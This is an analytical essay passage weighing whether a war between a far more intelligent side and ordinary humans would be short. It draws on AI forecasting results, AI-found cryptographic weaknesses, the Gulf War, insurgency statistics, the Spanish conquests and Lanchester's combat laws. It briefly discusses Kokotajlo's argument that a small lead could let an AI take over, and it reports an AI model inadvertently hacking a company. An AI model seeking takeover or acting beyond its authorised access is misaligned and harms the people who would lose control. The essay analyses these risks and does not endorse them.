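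Another reply is that people will hand over control whether or not it is wise. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Dkalish locates the disagreement in the step from capability to power, and argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push AI past any obstacles. A government that expects to lose a war has an even stronger motive to hand over control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended his own view as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. People who expect an enormous gap usually expect such a discontinuity. He ended the talk with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence", a phrase that would fit Kurzweil's views.

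### Problems that extra thought does little to solve

Some problems are chaotic, so small errors in the initial data grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose a weather model has grid points ten kilometres apart, that halving the distance halves the initial error, and that errors double every two days. Each halving then adds two days of useful forecast but takes sixteen times as much computing, because there are twice as many points in each of three dimensions and the time steps must be half as long. De Garis's factor of 10^24 would allow about twenty halvings, or forty more days. By then the points would be a centimetre apart, and somebody would have to measure the wind and temperature at every one of them. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster than large ones.

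Believers in a decisive lead can answer that winning doesn't require much prediction. A navy can build ships that survive a storm it cannot forecast forty days ahead. A side with enough of an advantage can choose plans that work whatever the enemy does, or move so fast that it only needs to forecast the next hour.

Other problems are slow to solve because they require experiments. Thorstad uses a result about algorithms that also applies to laboratories. If one-tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. In a weapons programme that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for test results, infinitely fast thought would only double the pace.

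Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects a much smarter mind to need fewer tests. He points out that each bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty such answers are therefore enough, in principle, to pick out one possibility from a million, though human researchers rarely come close to that efficiency. This limit applies to the number of answers a perfect reasoner needs, not to how long each one takes to arrive. If every test takes six months and depends on the one before, twenty tests take ten years. A clever researcher would try to run tests in parallel or choose faster ones, so the work would probably take much less than ten years but would still be far from instant.

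Narayanan and Kapoor thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible in persuading others to act against their own interests and in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at either, especially when those humans work in teams. They criticized existing tests of persuasion because the people being persuaded risked nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that they could give to charity. A soldier being persuaded to open a gate would have much more at stake.

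There is now good evidence on forecasting. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the Metaculus professionals by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, meaning two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. The professionals did better as individuals. Four of the ten finished ahead of every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

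The forecaster de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the best language models can now almost compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that they could not. In late August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI systems finished first and second when it closed in September. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes this, but founders have good reason to tell such stories, and those who lost money are unlikely to talk about it at conferences.

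So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly survived. People and bots may both have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or the bots may be passing through the human level on their way up, as chess programs did in the 1990s. The tie fits either explanation, and the next few seasons should help decide between them. Even at equal accuracy, bots have the advantage of being cheap to run, which the contest doesn't measure. A general staff could ask them about every bridge, regiment and minister on the other side, which is more than ten professionals could keep up with.

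### Which of these a war resembles

In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. This is strong evidence that machines can outthink the best people in at least one demanding field, and it is no longer reasonable to claim that they only rearrange what humans already know. It is weaker evidence about war, because a mathematical problem does not change or involve an opponent, and a computer can check the finished proof line by line.

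Codebreaking, which is also mathematics, is a closer case because success gives the codebreaker something to use against an opponent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that researchers found with one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today.

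The companies had told the American government, and they are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. An attacker who had made such a discovery in wartime would have told no one. Until the other side changed its codes, the attacker could have read its messages and perhaps forged its orders, a real power gained by thought alone. The advantage would have been temporary, because the defenders already had a replacement to switch to. And since two companies made discoveries of this kind independently, an attacker may have only a slight lead over its nearest rival, even if its lead over someone with no AI is enormous.

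Hacking, another of Bostrom's superpowers, is also no longer speculative. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the most powerful of these capabilities to trusted testers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories of an open letter said they expected more attacks and more complicated ones, but also pointed out that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. If only one side has such models, it gains in both attack and defense, but it is unclear which side gains if both have them.

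The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the discoverers' code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results are much harder to check, and even a computer-verified proof helps only if people have stated the theorem correctly. A war plan is hardest of all to check, because nobody finds out whether it works until the war begins. This makes it harder to trust an AI's war plans and to train the AI to make better ones. A developer can have an AI attempt a million proofs and reward the valid ones, but can't use that method with real wars.

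A machine can fight a million simulated wars, and some parts of war are easy to simulate. The physics of a missile and an interceptor is well understood, and so are the routes of supply trucks and the search patterns of drones. Machines will very likely end up as far ahead of people in these areas as they are in chess. But no one has a simulator that predicts whether a government will surrender, or what a conquered city will do in the third year of an occupation. Those problems are more like the forecasting questions on Metaculus, except that the people whose actions are being predicted are also trying to deceive the forecaster.

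A side that wanted only to destroy the enemy's army could therefore win with abilities that machines already have or are clearly acquiring. Getting people to obey would depend on forecasting and persuasion, and nobody has yet shown that extra intelligence helps much with either.

Chance also matters more in a short war than in a long one. Clausewitz thought war was more bound up with chance than any other human activity. A slightly better side with a 55 percent chance of winning each engagement loses a war of one engagement 45 percent of the time. If victory goes to whichever side wins most of 101 independent engagements, the better side wins about 84 percent of the time, and over 1,001 engagements it wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real engagements are not independent, since the loser of one has less to fight the next with, but a small advantage in skill still generally needs a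 long war to become a near certainty. To be sure of winning in a week, a side needs a lead too large for bad luck to reverse.

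## What wars between unequal sides show

When Kurzweil claimed that the war would be short, the only unequal war he mentioned was a hypothetical one between the Amish and the United States. The Amish would certainly lose, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with technology. One reason is that there are few of them. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people, including children, live in North America, or about one for every eight hundred other Americans. Their numbers double roughly every twenty years, but even at that rate there would be fewer than three million in 2080, around the time of de Garis's war.

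The Amish would also refuse to fight. According to Peaceful Societies, a website about communities that avoid violence, they believe Christ forbids them to take part in any warfare. They do not defend themselves against attackers, and they abandon their farms and move when neighbours or governments turn hostile. Amish America's *The Amish & Nonresistance* suggests that they would call themselves "nonresistant" rather than pacifist, since they refuse to join police forces or sue anyone as well as to fight in wars. An army with muskets could beat them as quickly as an army with drones, so a quick victory over them would be no evidence that technology wins wars.

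The Amish do use technology, but selectively. The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, the writer Kevin Kelly's account of several visits, describes a furniture workshop where a diesel engine the size of a dump truck compresses air to drive the saws, sanders and drills. Amish families who won't own a car hire vans with drivers. Farmers plant genetically modified corn because it spares them pitching broken stalks by hand. The bishop may let someone try a new device on condition that they give it up if the community decides it does harm. De Garis's Terrans would be selective too, and could keep every weapon that doesn't require an artilect.

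Kelly's impression was that the Amish live about fifty years behind everyone else. That is a long time for household goods, but an army fifty years behind in 2026 would have the weapons of 1976, which included hydrogen bombs on intercontinental missiles.

Kurzweil was speaking off the cuff, and he may have meant that the capability gap will be so wide that the unenhanced would do no better than the Amish even if they had armies and intended to use them. In that case, the comparison only illustrates how large he thinks the gap will be. Evidence for his claim has to come from wars in which the weaker side was armed and fought back.

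### The Gulf War

In 1993, Kurzweil had in mind the unequal war of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. He thought the coalition's computers had "total control" of the battlefield, and he credited engineers at the Pentagon's contractors rather than General Norman Schwarzkopf, who was famous for his flanking manoeuvre. He also noted that precise weapons had killed remarkably few Iraqi civilians compared with the bombing of Vietnam.

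The 1991 Gulf War was lopsided enough to need special explanation. According to Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an army of hundreds of thousands in under six weeks and lost 240 dead. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses was too high, the best by a factor of three and some official ones reportedly by a factor of more than 200. Experts can therefore badly underestimate how one-sided a war will be, which gives some support to Kurzweil's claim.

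Biddle, a political scientist, does not think technology alone explains the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and he estimates that at least 600 fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The US Marines attacked with tanks of a 1960s design that lacked the Army's thermal sights and modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the best tanks almost always lose to a very skilful practice enemy using imitation Soviet ones.

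Biddle argues that the winning side lost so few people because its new weapons made ordinary Iraqi mistakes far more deadly. Bad soldiering alone doesn't explain the low losses, since other armies have fought as badly as Iraq's and nobody had beaten them with so few losses. At the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, an American troop of 21 armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi ones in about forty minutes. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert and barely slowed a tank round. Their outposts sent no warning. Many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run to their shelters, away from their tanks.

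The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army simulated this battle on a computer, vehicle by vehicle, and then reran the simulation with changes. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
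| As in 1991 | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

With both mistakes corrected, the simulated Iraqis destroyed more than 70 percent of the attacking force, even against the technology of 1991, and their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Correcting only one mistake hardly helped them. American skill mattered as well. When the programmers had the Americans arrive strung out instead of in a tight formation, with all else as in 1991, the Americans lost more than 25 vehicles. Biddle grants that a simulation is not reality, but the results agree with what happened on the ground and at the training centre.

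Biddle's analysis weakens the 1993 column more than the short-war claim, because the engineers did not win the war on their own. But a side with far better minds would presumably be more skilful as well as better armed, so it would make fewer mistakes and notice more of its enemy's. Biddle argues that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, which would favour Kurzweil's enhanced people.

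On the other hand, the Iraqis could have corrected their mistakes easily. They needed to dig their tanks into the ground and send a one-word radio message, which Western armies had been posting lookouts to do since the First World War. A far more intelligent attacker might exploit mistakes that no human defender knows how to correct, but the Gulf War is not evidence of that, because any competent sergeant could have pointed out the Iraqis' mistakes.

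The coalition also had a modest aim, which was to force the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, a small country whose people wanted it gone. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) says the United States reached its objectives quickly and with fairly small losses, but ended the war haphazardly. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

### Casualties and aims

In 2003 the United States went to war with Iraq again, with the larger aim of replacing its government. It took Baghdad in three weeks, and then an insurgency began. The enemy was the same as in 1991 and the American technological lead was, if anything, wider, but replacing the government required the population's cooperation.

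In early 2005, with the insurgency in Iraq well under way, Ball asked Kurzweil how he would answer sceptics who pointed out that vast technological superiority had not spared the United States significant casualties. Kurzweil said that American deaths in the Gulf War, the Balkans and Iraq were on the order of a thousand, compared with something like 100,000 in Vietnam and many more in earlier wars. He thought television distorted people's sense of this, because single battles of the Second World War had caused tens of thousands of casualties and the public saw only grainy newsreels weeks later. The official American death toll in Vietnam is about 58,000, so his figure of 100,000 is right only as an order of magnitude, which is how he offered it.

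That was a fair answer to a question about casualties. It supports part of what Kurzweil later claimed, because a side that loses few people has in one sense won easily. But it doesn't show whether that side achieved what it went to war for. In 1995 Vietnam's government put its own side's military dead at 1.1 million, about nineteen for every American. South Vietnamese troops did much of that killing, but by any count the United States lost far fewer people than its enemy, and it still failed to save South Vietnam.

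In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) did not use battle losses to classify the outcomes of wars against insurgents, because a state can win nearly every engagement and still lose the war if the insurgents outlast it. Such outcomes can be hard to judge, as in Iraq. About 4,500 American soldiers had died there when the troops left at the end of 2011. An elected government had replaced Saddam Hussein's, as the United States had intended, but within three years the jihadist group Islamic State had captured Mosul and American forces were returning.

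### How often the weaker side wins

Famous wars can be found to support almost any view of unequal conflict, so a count is more useful than examples. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examined the wars of 1800 to 1998 in the Correlates of War, a standard catalogue, and found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of the asymmetric ones, and won more often as time went on. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states have commitments elsewhere, and called the war asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. By this measure, the Amish would have zero power because they have no soldiers.

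Arreguín-Toft thinks the result depends mainly on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its forces, while an indirect strategy targets the enemy's will. For the weaker side, an indirect strategy means guerrilla warfare. For the stronger side, it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly through attacks on civilians. The weaker side can avoid its opponent's superior power and prolong the war if the two sides use different approaches, but it has no protection from that power if they use the same one.

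The numbers fit his theory. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches were the same and 4.9 years when they were opposite.

But Arreguín-Toft's percentages imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of the 170 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of those, and about 35 of the 148 wars in which both sides used the same approach. So most of its victories happened without the mismatch that is supposed to explain them. Its 30 percent win rate is also higher because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

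His measure of power leaves out technology. Two armies of the same size from equally populous countries count as equals even if one has rifles and the other has spears. His figures are therefore good evidence that numbers don't guarantee victory, but only indirect evidence about Kurzweil's claim. They still suggest some caution about calling such a war short, since even the wars that should have been quick took more than two and a half years on average.

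Ruthlessness improves the stronger side's chances against guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft argues that this is because guerrillas need places to hide and civilians to feed them, and an enemy without scruples can destroy both. Russia beat the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus only after cutting down most of the forests of Chechnya and bringing its heavy guns within range of the tribes' mountain forts. In South Africa, the Boers chose to go on fighting as guerrillas in 1900 partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. An enhanced side that was willing to confine or kill whole populations would probably do better than the averages, but its war could still be long. The war in the Caucasus lasted from 1830 to 1859.

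Lyall and Wilson directly studied the role of technology in 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, all wars in which the weaker side fought as guerrillas. The great powers defeated 81 percent of their insurgent enemies before the First World War and only 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the rate fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. A draw does not count as a win in these rates.

Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to the motor vehicle. Soldiers in a nineteenth-century army bought, demanded or stole food and fodder from the inhabitants every day, and in doing so they learned the language, the local quarrels and who might be willing to inform. A modern army brings its own supplies and travels in armoured vehicles, so it has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else. When it punishes the wrong people, it makes new enemies.

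To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided armies since 1918 into four groups by the number of soldiers per vehicle. The estimated probability of victory was 50 percent lower for the most mechanized group, with 108 or fewer soldiers per vehicle, than for the least mechanized, with 834 or more. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 89 percent, so the effect could be small or very large. Foreign help for the insurgents had a larger estimated effect, lowering the probability by 87 percent, and being a foreign occupier lowered it by 59 percent. Mechanization also spread in the same decades as nationalism and the end of the colonial empires. Lyall and Wilson tried to separate these influences, but statistical controls cannot do so completely.

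None of this proves that advanced technology loses wars. Armies built those vehicles to fight other armies, and against guerrillas they lacked information, which an intelligent opponent should be good at getting. In the 2005 interview, Kurzweil described a Pentagon project called Smart Dust, whose tiny sensors were meant to detect the movements of people over a large area. He expected later versions to search for specific individuals, and to carry out attacks within about ten years. No army had such swarms by 2015. An army that did have them could know as much about a district as a nineteenth-century army did, without having to forage there. But following a man to a meeting is easier than finding out whether he would betray the others, and the older armies won partly because they could find out both.

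The statistics also leave out many of the wars most like the one Kurzweil described, and this limitation works in his favour. Lyall and Wilson define an insurgency as a protracted struggle and include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. A war that ended in a week with no losses for the winner would not qualify. Lyall and Wilson admit that their count for the nineteenth century is too low, particularly if states wiped out some insurgent groups entirely. Arreguín-Toft likewise requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. Both samples are therefore a guide to what happens once the weaker side has managed to keep fighting, but Kurzweil claims it would be defeated before then.

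### What each side has to lose

The best-known explanation of why strong countries lose to weak ones comes from the political scientist Andrew Mack. His paper *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, published in January 1975, three months before the fall of Saigon, argues that a large lead in power is itself a cause of defeat. As Arreguín-Toft summarizes the argument, the weaker side is fighting for its survival, while the stronger side is too powerful for its survival to be at stake and so cares less about winning. When the war goes on longer than the stronger side's people expected, voters in a democracy or rival elites in a dictatorship force their government to give up.

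Vietnam was Arreguín-Toft's main case. By his measure, the United States was about fifty times as powerful as North Vietnam in 1965. American troops destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in almost every pitched battle. The North Vietnamese studied those battles and began fighting so close to American soldiers that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men. They also moved resources into the guerrilla war. The United States bombed North Vietnam for more than three years to make it stop supporting the guerrillas, but North Vietnam's leaders never considered changing their aims. By 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that if North Vietnam could be broken at all, it would take something close to genocide. The United States had the weapons to go that far, but it did not have enough at stake to justify using them.

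Arreguín-Toft has several objections to Mack's theory. Strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't, as the United States did when it feared that one country after another would fall to communism. The theory also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end before either side has had time to tire of them. And if the gap in power determines the gap in resolve, the weaker side's share of victories in wars with similar gaps in power should have stayed constant over time, but it has risen.

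Afghanistan fits Mack's argument fairly well. The Soviet Union left in 1989 after nearly a decade of war. The United States overthrew the Taliban government in about two months at the end of 2001, and the publisher of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* said it explained how the Americans had won there in a few months. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. The United States withdrew even though about 2,400 of its soldiers had died in twenty years, a very low toll by the standards Kurzweil applied in 2005.

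However, Mack's explanation mostly does not apply to de Garis's war. In that war, the Terrans intend to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs, who would be fighting for their lives and could not decide after ten years that the war had been a mistake. When both sides are fighting to survive, the stronger one loses its usual reason for giving up. This is a problem for people who cite Vietnam against Kurzweil, because the strong country in that war could lose and still survive.

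Mack's argument fits better if the enhanced are as far ahead as Kurzweil imagined in 2001, when he wrote that machines could look after the unenhanced with a tiny fraction of their thinking. People that far ahead might be fighting over something that hardly matters to them, such as who governs a region they have no use for, and might well give it up. But they would be under less pressure to leave if machines did their fighting and no one on their side died.

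### Cortés and Pizarro

People who expect a quick victory have better precedents than the Gulf War in the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. (Afonso seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the 1500s and 1510s.) Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, made the case for these precedents in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The essay is about whether an AI could take over the world, but its examples are wars between people, so they bear just as directly on Kurzweil's claim.

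Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 soldiers and sixteen horses. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was larger than almost any city in Europe. The city surrendered to him in August 1521. In November 1532, at Cajamarca in Peru, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa among his followers, killed thousands of them in an afternoon, and lost no Spanish soldiers. A year later Pizarro had reached Cuzco, the Inca capital.

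Kokotajlo stresses how small the Spaniards' advantages were. They had steel, horses, ships and a few slow guns, but this was long before the industrial revolution. They knew little about the countries they were invading, and they quarrelled among themselves. Cortés had to fight another Spanish expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo argues that if a lead like that was enough to conquer an empire in a couple of years, an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take over either. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, which counts only people and soldiers, the Spaniards would have been by far the weaker side.

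One of historians' two main objections is that disease helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses and before he came back to besiege it. It killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic that had probably spread ahead of the Spaniards seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Readers pressed Kokotajlo on this point, and he added a caveat that the lesson may hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

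The other objection is that the Spaniards had local allies throughout. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), disputes the idea that a handful of exceptional men conquered America. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés and then joined him. They saw themselves as winning their own war with useful foreign help. Others joined him too, and by the final siege he had at least tens of thousands of allies and fewer than a thousand Spaniards.

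Neither objection is enough to dismiss the precedent. Smallpox also killed Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies, including one of their principal lords, so it did not weaken only the Aztecs. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), argues that the technological gap was real and that the Aztecs themselves recognized it at once. Getting other people to fight for you is also a skill, and those who fear a superintelligent AI usually expect it to do what Cortés did, finding out who hates whom and offering to help. But the alliances do show that he could win quickly because the people he was invading were not united against him. If all of central Mexico had fought his force of 500, his men would very likely have died there.

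The conquests also took longer than is often assumed, and Restall includes their supposed completion among the myths he rejects. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, raised an enormous army and besieged Cuzco for months. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Pizarro won within a few years at most if winning means destroying the enemy's main army, but if the war lasted until resistance ended, most of his men died before it was over.

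Kokotajlo also chose his cases because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and four came back. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback, and destroyed or forced the evacuation of every Spanish city in the south around 1600. They stayed independent until the 1880s. The Spaniards brought much the same technology to Chile as to Peru, and the Mapuche had far fewer people than the Incas. But the Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital to occupy. If de Garis's Terrans had just taken over a world government, they would be more like the Incas, though that might change once their leaders were captured.

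### Both sides were human

The two sides in each of these wars had the same kind of brain. Cortés had better equipment than the Aztecs and could draw on decades of Spanish experience in the Caribbean, but he was not inherently more intelligent. The Americans in Vietnam and the coalition in 1991 had computers, but people still made the decisions, and their minds were no better than their opponents'. The first premise of the short-war claim allows for a side that is only better equipped, and many such wars have been fought, with mixed results. There has never been a war of the kind Kurzweil cares about most, in which one side can think far better than the other.

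The weaker side's successes in these wars depended on understanding its enemy. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, Aztec warriors learned to dodge cannon fire by running in zigzags, and they fixed captured Spanish swords to poles to use against horses. Manco's men rode captured horses. The North Vietnamese learned the limits of American firepower from a few lost battles. Human enemies repeat their methods, and other humans can understand those methods once they have seen them. People might not be able to learn in this way from an opponent that changed its methods faster than they could study them, or whose methods they could not understand at all. In that case, the historical record makes the weaker side's chances look better than they are.

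The comparison with these wars could also be misleading in the other direction. The stronger side rarely lost through stupidity. The Americans knew early on that the bombing of North Vietnam was not working, and McNamara rated the military value of the destroyed targets at zero in his own reports, but nothing the Americans were willing to do would make the other side stop. A cleverer government might have seen this sooner and stayed out, which would have saved many lives but not won the war.

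The closest precedent for a conflict across a real gap in intelligence is what people have done to other animals, and the results vary widely. Polynesian settlers with simple tools exterminated the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, within perhaps two centuries. Mosquitoes, de Garis's own comparison, still kill more than half a million people a year by spreading malaria, despite a century of insecticides. People are large, breed slowly and need a lot of food, so they resemble moa more than mosquitoes. But people can also build weapons and try to work out an enemy's plans, which neither animal could do, so neither case is much of a guide to how long people could hold out.

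## Turning intelligence into armed force

The more intelligent side would still have to destroy or disarm its enemy, and the short-war claim assumes it could do so without suffering ruinous retaliation. Kurzweil expects enhanced people to be the majority, but if the technology stayed expensive, they might be a small elite, and their weapons would have to make up for their lack of numbers.

### How large a lead offsets numbers

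During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two rules for weighing the effectiveness of soldiers against their number. His linear law describes fighting with swords or spears, in which a soldier can fight only one opponent at a time. The larger army's surplus soldiers have to wait their turn, so numbers and skill count equally. A side outnumbered ten to one can match its enemy if its soldiers are ten times as effective, with each killing ten enemies before dying. The law also covers artillery that fires blindly into an area, because a larger army has more guns but also offers more targets.

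Lanchester's square law describes aimed fire, in which every unit can shoot at any enemy. Suppose one side has A units that each remove a enemies a day, and the other has B units that each remove b. Then A shrinks by bB a day, and B shrinks by aA. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one rate by the other and integrates, which gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

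aA² − bB² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, only B can reach zero, so the side with A units wins. Numbers count twice because each extra unit adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy one more target. A side facing ten times its own number therefore needs more than 100 times the effectiveness per unit. At exactly 100 times, neither side wins because both forces shrink together towards zero, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out for the general case of evenly balanced forces.

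Suppose the enhanced have 1,000 units that each remove two enemies a day, and their opponents have 10,000 units that each remove 0.01, or one enemy every hundred days. The enhanced side's strength is 2 × 1,000², or 2,000,000, and the other side's is 0.01 × 10,000², or 1,000,000. The enhanced win, and the difference of 1,000,000 must equal twice the square of the number of survivors, so about 707 of their units are left. The length of the battle comes from solving the two equations for time:

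days = artanh(√(1,000,000 / 2,000,000)) / √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.881 / 0.141 ≈ 6.2

(Artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, a function on most scientific calculators.) That is a short war but not a very easy win, because the winning side loses 29 percent of its force in a week.

If each enhanced unit removes only 0.9 enemies a day, the enhanced side's strength falls to 900,000. It is wiped out after about 19 days, while about 3,162 of its opponents survive, even though each of its units is 90 times as effective as an opposing unit. Under the linear law, the enhanced side would have won easily.

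| Enemies each enhanced unit removes a day | Linear law | Square law | Square law, enemy in two halves, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wins, 950 left | Wins, 707 left | Wins, 866 left |
| 0.9 | Wins, 889 left | Loses | Wins, 667 left |

The last column applies MacKay's result that a small force divides its enemy's strength by N if it can fight the enemy in N equal parts, one at a time. Finding the enemy, predicting where it will go and keeping its parts from helping each other all depend on information, so a more intelligent side might gain more from choosing when and where to fight than from building better weapons.

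MacKay also describes an open battle in which the square law does not apply to a small, very effective force. Its units have more targets than they can shoot at, and only as many enemies can fire back as it has units. With the 0.9 rate from the example, the enhanced would still have half their force when the enemy was down to about 110 units. But this would take ten weeks, because the enhanced would spend longer and longer looking for the remaining targets.

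### What the equations leave out

In Lanchester's equations, units never hide, retreat, surrender or run out of ammunition, and factories don't replace the ones lost. The equations also leave out deception, where a lead in intelligence might matter most.

Lanchester's equations fit real battles badly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the square law on the battles of Kursk and Iwo Jima. The law's estimates of German strength in the early fighting at Kursk were off by about 7 percent, and in several cases it did worse than guessing the average. MacKay reports that when researchers let the exponents vary, the best values differed greatly between battles, so the equations are little use for predicting any particular one. An analysis of many battles by Hartley, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of 0.7 where the square law has 2. With that exponent, a side outnumbered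 ten to one would need only about five times the effectiveness of its enemy. The lead required is therefore between five and a hundred times, depending on the kind of fighting, which is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion.

The equations also treat a side's effectiveness as independent of what its enemy does. In the simulations of 73 Easting, correcting the two Iraqi mistakes cut the American kill ratio from 43:1 to less than 1:1. An enemy that learns can therefore erase most of a lead without building anything new, unless the other side keeps finding new mistakes to exploit.

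### Cheap drones

The war in Ukraine has made accurate weapons much cheaper. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) calculates that an army could buy more than 130 small attack drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten hit its target, the drones would do thirteen times as much damage for the same money. Ukraine has the world's 57th largest economy and can make four million drones a year.

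Davis argues that Lanchester's laws now apply only when the two sides are close together, because a drone behaves more like a guided missile than a bullet. Wayne Hughes, an American naval captain, developed equations for missiles that arrive in salvos and that the target can shoot down. Suppose each ship can fire four missiles and intercept three, and one hit sinks it. If two ships fire eight missiles at three others, the defenders stop all eight. A third attacker raises the salvo to twelve, so three missiles get through and sink all three targets. If the attackers fire first, the defenders may sink before they can fire back. Hughes concluded that a weaker fleet could destroy a stronger one this way, which he summed up as "fire effectively first".

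On land, a large formation within range of drones attracts more of them, so troops have to spread out, gather briefly to take a position, and spread out again. Attacking a whole country would require troops to gather many times, which makes a quick conquest harder for any army that still depends on soldiers and vehicles.

Cheap drones also give the unenhanced a way to fight. In 1991, Iraq's weapons were far less precise than the coalition's, but in 2026 a poor country or a large militia can buy precise drones in large numbers. These drones don't require an artilect, so de Garis's Terrans could use them too.

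However, the same economics could cancel the numerical advantage of a large population. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) reports that in March 2026 writers in the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* cited the square law in favour of drone swarms. They argued that a side able to mass-produce cheap drones can win through quantity, and that drones don't get tired or frightened. If machines do the fighting, the A and B in Lanchester's equations stand for numbers of machines, and having ten times as many people is no advantage to a side with a tenth as many factories. If copies of an AI could also outnumber human workers, as Karnofsky argues, the enhanced might have the larger army as well as the better one. The outcome would then depend on which side can build more of these weapons and keep building them once the war has begun.

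### Military autonomy in 2026

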